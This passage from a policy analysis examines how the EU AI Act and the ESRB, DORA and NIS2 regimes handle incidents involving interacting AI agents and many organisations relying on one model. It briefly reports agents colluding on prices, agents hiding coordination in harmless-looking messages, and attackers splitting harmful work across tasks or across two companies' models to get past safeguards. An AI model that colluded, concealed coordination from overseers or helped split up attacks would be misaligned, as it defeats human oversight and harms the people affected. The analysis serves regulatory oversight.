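The AI Office could work this out by comparing the two reports. Each final report should contain some of the other agent's messages, because the root cause analysis has to include the model's inputs. If the times matched, the order in which the agents acted would reveal the loop. This assumes that both developers have the logs. According to the Code, such information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a provider hears of an incident.

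### Would the developers report at all?

The hospital ran out of saline during a flu outbreak, so its staff may blame the flu. If nobody tells the developers that AI agents were involved, their ten days to report the incident don't start. Signatories do have to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, but a story about a saline shortage might not mention AI.

Even a developer that knew the facts could argue that no serious incident had taken place. The draft guidance defines a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or as its documentation states, and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The wholesaler's agent was meant to stop hoarding, and it stopped what looked like hoarding. But the draft also gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example and warns against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions.

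The draft also quotes the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which covers a series of events in which the "use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to serious harm. That definition would clearly cover serious harm caused by two agents that both worked as intended. The Commission wants to align its approach with the OECD's where possible, but its guidance can't replace the Act's wording.

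The draft's test for causation is more favourable to catching such a failure. An AI system causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" wouldn't have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Two agents in a loop can both meet this test, because the deliveries would have continued if either one's contribution had been removed.

The test works less well with larger groups. Suppose agents at twenty hospitals ordered too much, and orders from any fifteen were enough to make the wholesaler's agent suspend deliveries. Removing any one hospital's agent wouldn't have prevented the suspension, so each of the twenty providers could deny causing it, even though their agents caused it together. The Antwerp firm, whose agent stopped the deliveries, couldn't use that argument.

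### The critics and the replies

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. The three writers want the guidance to recognise explicitly that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and that harm can build up over several events. Two of them work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies such risks.

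The hospital example supports the criticism of Article 73. That criticism applies less to Commitment 9, which covers a model's indirect involvement and requires reports to describe a chain of events instead of a single cause. But Commitment 9 still uses the Act's definition of a serious incident and refers to "the model involved", in the singular.

One example from Fernández Ashman and colleagues is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided the operation into harmless-looking tasks to hide its purpose from Claude. The paper argues that such an attack wouldn't clearly be reportable under the draft guidance. But Commitment 9 expressly includes cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days, so the attack would probably be reportable under that commitment.

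An attacker could make detection harder by splitting the work between two companies' models. Nugteren describes a 2024 experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with Meta's Llama 2 70B. Together, the models produced vulnerable software in 43 percent of cases, compared with less than 3 percent for either model alone. The models are old, but the same method would still leave each company with records of only its own part of the work.

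Another of their examples, the German petrol stations, would fall outside the Act's definition even with better guidance, because drivers who pay a few cents too much for petrol haven't suffered any of the harms it lists. Nugteren accepts that competition law may be a better way to deal with this kind of collusion.

Nugteren's main objection is that model providers and system providers report to different authorities, and that each company reports only what appears in its own logs. Nugteren concludes that no single authority gets a complete picture. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents in general, rules based on each provider's disclosures don't deal adequately with responsibility spread across many companies.

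The conclusion about authorities is slightly overstated. Because national authorities must pass on every serious incident, all the reports on a high-risk system could eventually reach the Commission, which also receives the model providers' reports through the AI Office. But nobody has a duty to match them. The draft guidance covers the Commission's own role in a single unfinished line that mentions an alert system. If the French and Belgian authorities each forwarded a report about a different agent, an official would have to notice that both concerned the same weekend.

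Both papers also criticize the draft for giving outsiders, such as researchers and users, no way to report an incident. That matters because a pharmacist who buys from several wholesalers might spot a pattern that no provider can see. Commitment 9 again does better, because it requires signatories to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting to the company or the authorities. But a pharmacist who doesn't know which model is involved might not know which company to contact.

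Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. A provider that can't reconstruct how its agent changed can't explain the change in an incident report. They advise providers to make a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. With this inventory, the Nantes firm would know that its agent deals with the wholesaler's ordering system, but it might not know that another AI agent runs that system.

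In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues noted that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's May draft covers how to classify linked agents, but not how their providers should investigate an incident together.

### How hard is it to find the agent at fault?

Even complete records may not make the cause obvious. Nugteren reports on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025), in which AI models examined the logs of groups of agents that had failed at a task. The models identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the step where it went wrong in only 14.2 percent.

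Human experts also found the failures difficult to label. They needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion, and were uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of the cases.

Current models would probably do much better, so the percentages likely understate what an investigator could achieve today. But METR had trouble with unreliable AI analysts after the July attack, which suggests that the problem remains even for investigators with access to the records.

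A cross-company incident would be harder to investigate in one respect, since each provider would start with only part of the log. Nugteren argues that if experts struggle with all the records, a provider can't be expected to diagnose such a failure alone. The saline case also has no faulty step, so an investigator would have to replay the exchange with one agent's rule changed and see whether deliveries continued. That would require access to both agents.

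### Would the reports reveal a shared fault?

A shared blind spot should be easier to trace than a loop between agents. The draft guidance gives the example of an AI system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition. A triage tool that overlooks a heart attack without chest pain fits this example.

Each provider would report its own tool's mistake as a separate incident. If providers of different tools sent the Commission twenty reports about the same kind of patient, the Commission could suspect a common cause without any company's logs. It would still have to find out which models the tools use, and whether human doctors miss the same patients.

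If the tools are medical devices, though, reports under the AI Act might not record the failure. Article 73 limits reports on these devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so a missed heart attack would be reported to the authorities under the separate rules on medical devices.

The draft guidance describes a similar limit for electricity and the other listed infrastructure, because operators already report disruptions under other EU laws. It gives the example of a system that rations power and systematically cuts off low-income areas. The system's provider would have to report this under the AI Act as a breach of the right to non-discrimination. If the same system blacked out the whole region, the provider generally wouldn't have to report it under Article 73. The draft is inconsistent here, since an earlier passage also treats some disruptions reported under those other laws as serious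 incidents under the AI Act if they are irreversible.

The model's provider would still have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But a disruption to infrastructure counts by itself only if it is irreversible, and most blackouts are reversible. If a faulty model cut the power in several countries for one night, its provider would have to report the incident only if the blackout also caused a listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

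## How do other EU regimes supervise shared dependence, and what could the AI Act borrow?

No official has a duty to match incident reports from different AI companies. In finance, several institutions have similar duties. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own, and many banks that passed had bought the same sorts of mortgage securities. The EU kept those checks, known as microprudential supervision, and added macroprudential supervision to find risks in what firms share and in how they depend on one another.

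### The European Systemic Risk Board

EU legislators gave this task to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010. Its members include the heads of the ECB and the national central banks. The Board gathers information from supervisors and central banks, usually in aggregated form, ranks the risks to the financial system, and sends warnings and recommendations to the authorities that can act on them. It doesn't license, inspect or fine anyone. Authorities can decline a recommendation but must justify doing so.

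The Board can warn about a risk that many firms share, even if none of them matters alone. For example, it could issue one warning about a thousand small funds that all held the same bond. The AI Act has no equivalent for the twenty smaller models that miss the same heart attacks, because the Commission has to designate each model separately.

The Board's Advisory Scientific Committee examined AI in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five known sources of systemic risk in finance:

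- liquidity mismatches, where firms fund long-term assets with money that investors can withdraw at once;
- common exposures, where many firms would lose from the same event;
- interconnectedness, where one firm's trouble spreads to others;
- a lack of substitutes for an important firm or service;
- leverage, meaning investment with borrowed money, which magnifies losses.

They then consider which features of AI worsen each source. The difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five, while concentration among a few providers and the similarity of models each worsen four. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that these counts don't measure danger. The counts also rest more on reasoning about mechanisms than on data.

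One of those mechanisms is a run. If hundreds of investment firms rely on one model and somebody finds a flaw in it, they might all sell the positions it recommended, because people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser once they see it make mistakes. Those sales could push prices down even if the flaw itself had cost little. Hospitals could face something similar if they all switched off a triage tool right after a scandal and had too few nurses to replace it.

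Ordinary stress tests could miss this danger because they trace which banks owe money to which others, and two banks that owe each other nothing can still use the same model. But herding existed before AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that four suppliers already had more than half the market for risk management software, and that flash crashes have so far done limited damage.

Their recommendations mostly adjust existing tools. Supervisors could require banks to hold more capital and cash, and central banks could prepare to lend to more kinds of firm at shorter notice. Firms would label financial products that use AI. AI providers would have a financial stake in the outcome, and firms using AI would have to show they understand its risks. Supervisors would need more staff and computing power, which EU countries could pool.

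The circuit breaker is probably the easiest of these tools to use outside finance. It halts trading once a price moves past a set limit, and it works even if nobody knows which program caused the move. A saline wholesaler could copy it by requiring staff approval before any hospital's allocation falls by more than a third in a day. In financial markets, circuit breakers can make prices more volatile near the limit and may drive trading to another country.

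Cecchetti and colleagues expect recalibrated tools to keep the financial system resilient, but they accept that concentrated providers and uniform models may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". Macroprudential authorities can't deal with those two problems at their source, because AI providers aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU.

### How DORA identifies critical suppliers

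The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does give financial supervisors some power over technology companies. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the process works:

1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. For critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors.
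2. Three EU authorities, for banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA), collect the data from these registers.
3. With national supervisors, they assess how critical each supplier is.
4. They notify the suppliers they consider critical, hear any objections and make a final decision.

Under Article 31 of DORA, the main criterion is how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services. The authorities also consider how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers rely on it (directly or through another supplier) for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

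This would solve a problem with the AI Act's count of business users, which can miss hospitals that get a model through a software firm. A bank that got a model this way could list the model's developer as a subcontractor in its register.

The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical third-party providers under DORA in November 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported on 3 December that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The list therefore includes no specialist model developers. Some of the 19 belong to groups that also develop models, but they were designated as technology suppliers to finance, not because of a particular model.

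At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials expected specialist AI developers to meet DORA's criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. Suppliers can request designation, but the officials gave no timetable.

The ECB has also become more concerned about shared AI suppliers. In November it published Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the research found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank that uses a model to score loans and a fund that uses the same model to pick shares could get into trouble on the same day. A list organised by supplier would show this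 connection, but a survey of credit-scoring tools would miss it because the fund would not be included.

### What supervisors can do with the information

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

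A supplier can refuse a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts. The AI Act's rules on models give the Commission no such power over hospitals. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that even in finance, control over designated cloud companies could be limited.

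DORA also produces sector-wide figures, because firms report their major incidents in a common format. Walker (2026) writes in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that the first annual report attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), the ECB separately reported that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier. The two figures measure different things, but neither could be calculated from one bank's records.

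Cecchetti and colleagues object that DORA covers critical suppliers only for cloud computing, and that it aims at resilience without considering the systemic risks that suppliers create. Their reading of DORA's scope seems too narrow, since ESMA describes services that range "from core infrastructure to business and data services". Their second objection is partly right, because the authorities consider systemic effects when they designate a supplier but afterwards mainly check how well it manages its own risks.

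This kind of oversight can deal with an outage, and probably with a faulty update that drops decimal commas, but it is poorly suited to a shared blind spot. If two suppliers' models both misjudge the same borrowers, each service may still be secure, available and working as specified, and DORA doesn't require anyone to compare the models' errors.

### Supply-chain assessments under NIS2

DORA covers only finance. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, also covers hospitals, electricity, transport and drinking water, among other sectors, so it is more relevant to a faulty update that hits a hospital and the electricity grid on the same morning.

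Article 22 of NIS2 allows EU-wide security assessments of the supply chain for a critical ICT service, system or product. The Commission selects which ones may need assessment. National authorities then carry out the assessments through the Cooperation Group, together with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The directive's preamble suggests considering how much organisations rely on the service, whether critical functions need it and whether alternatives exist.

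The EU's work on 5G mobile networks was the model for these assessments. In 2019, member states combined their national risk assessments, and in January 2020 they agreed on measures that included avoiding dependence on a single supplier. Each country decided how far to apply them, and some moved much faster than others.

A hosted AI model could plausibly count as a critical ICT service, but there doesn't seem to be a published NIS2 assessment of general-purpose models. If there were one, organisations covered by the directive would have to take its results into account when managing their suppliers. The Lille hospital might then learn that its main triage tool and its backup use the same model.

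The assessments concern the security of networks and information systems, so they suit outages, hacked suppliers and bad updates better than medical errors by a secure system. They also cover only one point in time, so without a register, somebody has to collect the data again for the next assessment.

### Four differences from the AI Act

| Regime | What triggers supervision | Whose data | Who analyses the whole | Remedies |
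|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | Signs of risk across the financial system | Supervisors and central banks | The Board | Warnings and recommendations, which authorities must follow or justify rejecting |
| DORA | The likely effect of a supplier's failure | Financial firms, then the supplier | The three EU authorities | Recommendations to the supplier and, as a last resort, orders to its customers |
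| NIS2, Article 22 | The Commission's choice of a critical service or product | National authorities and, through them, operators | The Cooperation Group with the Commission and ENISA | Operators take the results into account |
| AI Act, Chapter V | One model's capabilities or impact | Mainly the model's provider | The AI Office may, but has no explicit duty to | Measures against the provider, including fines and recall |

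Of these regimes, the AI Act has the strongest remedies against a model's provider but the weakest means of finding out who depends on the model. The financial regimes start by collecting data from the dependent organisations. DORA's trigger also avoids the argument about whether a risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities, because an old model could qualify if every bank needed it.

The Digital Services Act uses a different trigger, with its strictest duties beginning at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, partly because it isn't limited to the most advanced services. But a user count would miss a model that only hospital staff use, so the effect of a failure is a better measure for such a model.

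### Proposals that need no new law

Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Mila institute in Montreal who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, makes nine recommendations. The Commission could carry out most of them through guidance, standards and pilot projects.

**Guidance on interaction.** Providers can't test an agent with every possible partner, so Nugteren suggests that they examine how it behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that have other objectives. Providers would also tell customers if they hadn't tested it with other agents. The companies that build and use the final product would do most of the testing, since they know where it will operate. This would address interaction risk but require some extra testing. Guidance wouldn't reveal how many hospitals depend on one model, and it can't widen the Act's definition of systemic risk.

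The AI Office can encourage a review of the Code of Practice. Signatories to a new version could commit to estimating how many critical services use their models, releasing updates in stages and comparing their models' errors with those of rival models. These measures would address shared dependence and shared errors among frontier models. The extra work might be modest for a large company, but the Code is voluntary, so a provider that found the measures too demanding could leave it.

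**Shared test environments.** If 15 providers wanted to test their agents in pairs, they would need up to 105 separate arrangements, but only 15 connections to a common test environment. Testers could also use that environment to look for feedback loops, and to find shared errors by giving every model the same questions. Somebody would have to pay for it, keep it realistic and protect unreleased models. Nugteren wants pilots before the methods are written into a standard.

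**Agent identifiers.** A verifiable identifier would show which agent took an action, so investigators could connect records from different companies. Nugteren takes the idea from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which also discusses certifying an agent's properties. In the saline case, an identifier in each order would let an official match the hospital's log to the wholesaler's.

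The benefit of identifiers depends on how many agents carry them. If half of all agents do, and agents meet at random, both sides are identifiable in only a quarter of exchanges. At 90 percent adoption, the share is 81 percent. Businesses would also have to accept that the records could reveal whom they trade with.

Identifiers also don't show what agents are planning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look harmless even to an observer who sees all of them. Identifiers also don't help address monoculture unless they name the underlying model.

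Nugteren wants the Commission to set out when companies should investigate an incident together, what they should share and how the AI Office would coordinate them. Researchers and users could also report suspected incidents. Joint investigations would be the most direct help with a loop between two companies' agents, though only after the harm has happened. A company might refuse to share its logs because they could expose trade secrets or support a lawsuit against it, so voluntary pilots could fail in the most serious cases.

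Nugteren also proposes templates that buyers could use to specify how an agent should behave around other agents. The templates would cost little, and a hospital could add questions about which model a tool uses and whether the tool's backup uses the same one.

Singapore has taken a similar approach with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Nugteren notes the framework's warning that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Such guidance addresses the hospital and the wholesaler, which the AI Act's rules on models leave out. But each organisation still manages its own agents, and the guidance gives no authority a new power to compare them.

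### A change the Commission could make itself

The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating models by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission could use one to specify that a model's impact includes the number of critical services that would stop without it, much as DORA does.

That would help with an ordinary model used in most of Europe's hospitals. It would not address interaction risks and would do little about the twenty smaller models. A designated provider could still rely on the specificity condition in Article 3(65), which only an amendment can remove.

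### Proposals that need an amendment

The Act combines the definition of systemic risk with the choice of which models should carry the extra duties. Hacker and colleagues want legislators to separate the two. Their definition of systemic risk would no longer mention the most advanced models or the Union market. Legislators could still limit the duties with a threshold for computing power, capability, release date or company size, but they would present the threshold as a practical choice to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement.

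Under this change, the provider of a frontier model in hospitals couldn't dismiss a blind spot by showing that older models have it too. This would improve how the Act handles shared dependence and errors that frontier models share. Small models would stay outside the duties if legislators kept a high threshold. It would remain uncertain whether the Act covers interaction risks, because Hacker and colleagues keep the condition that harm can spread along the value chain, and the saline shortage arose between two chains. The drawback is that providers would have to assess more risks and would be less sure which ones to include.

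A register of critical dependence would help the AI Office more with monoculture. Hospitals, grid operators and other critical services would record which model and version each important tool uses, where it runs, how long they can work without it and what the backup is. If 10,000 organisations each spent 20 hours a year on this, it would take 200,000 hours, or about 125 full-time jobs. Software firms would also have to disclose which models their products contain.

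Such a register would show shared models and hosts. It wouldn't show whether different models make the same errors, but the AI Office could use it to identify models worth comparing. It would reveal little about interaction, since a hospital may not know that an agent handles its wholesaler's orders.

An explicit power of inquiry across providers would suit interaction risks better. Legislators could let the AI Office question any model provider or deployer about a risk that involves several models, without linking the request to that company's compliance. The AI Office could then collect both sides of the saline exchange, or test all twenty small models for the same blind spot. The Commission's sector inquiries under competition law offer a template, but its e-commerce inquiry took about two years. An AI inquiry that slow would describe models that companies had already replaced. A faster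 one would need more staff than the AI Office's safety unit now has. Companies would also have to answer questions even when nobody suspected them of wrongdoing.

### The case against extending the Act

Sector supervisors often know more than experts on language models about the harm a failure would cause. A banking supervisor, for example, knows what happens if payments stop for an hour. Financial firms already keep registers and report incidents under DORA, so a second set of forms could add cost without new information. Nugteren leaves some pricing collusion to competition law and accepts that energy, healthcare and finance may need rules of their own.

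This argument is strong for failures within one sector, but separate totals for each sector can miss failures that cross sectors. Suppose one model serves the main hospital in 60 percent of Europe's regions and the grid operator in 60 percent. Both could depend on it in anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of regions, and neither sector's supervisor can narrow that range alone. The overlap matters because a region that loses both services at once is in far more trouble than a region that loses only one.

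A central register would also be a target, because an attacker who stole it would learn which model to attack and which hospitals had no working backup. The EU could reduce this danger by leaving the details with sector supervisors and collecting only totals, as the ESRB usually does. But totals can't show overlaps within a region. As a compromise, supervisors could match their records region by region and pass on only the number of overlaps.

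There is also little evidence that new duties are needed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call their approach anticipatory because it addresses threats "not yet widely observed in practice". Most experiments with agents from several companies involve simulated markets, and public records of AI outages contain little about harm to critical services. Legislators who acted now might regulate the wrong thing.

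Cecchetti and colleagues warn that early rules can hold back useful technology, while late ones may come after authorities have lost control. They recommend introducing rules in phases. Weak evidence is a good reason not to restrict a model's sales or make hospitals switch suppliers, but it is much less of a reason to avoid joint tests and investigations, which would produce the missing evidence.

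### What the Article 112 review could change

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate, by 2 August 2028, whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, whether supervision needs strengthening, and whether the high-risk list needs new areas. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency for enforcement. It can propose amendments if it finds them necessary.

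The 2028 evaluation is the natural time to propose a power of inquiry across providers. Either review could lead to a new definition of systemic risk or a register. But the Commission doesn't have to wait for these reviews, since it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 without them.

The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, while the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission proposed an amendment in August 2028, it would become law between spring 2029 and late 2031 on similar timetables, and companies would probably get a transition period after that.

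The review will also need data that nobody is currently required to collect. In 2027, the AI Office could run a joint test of several providers' models, and the Cooperation Group could assess hospitals' dependence on AI under NIS2. Neither would require a change in the law, and together they could provide some of the data by August 2028.
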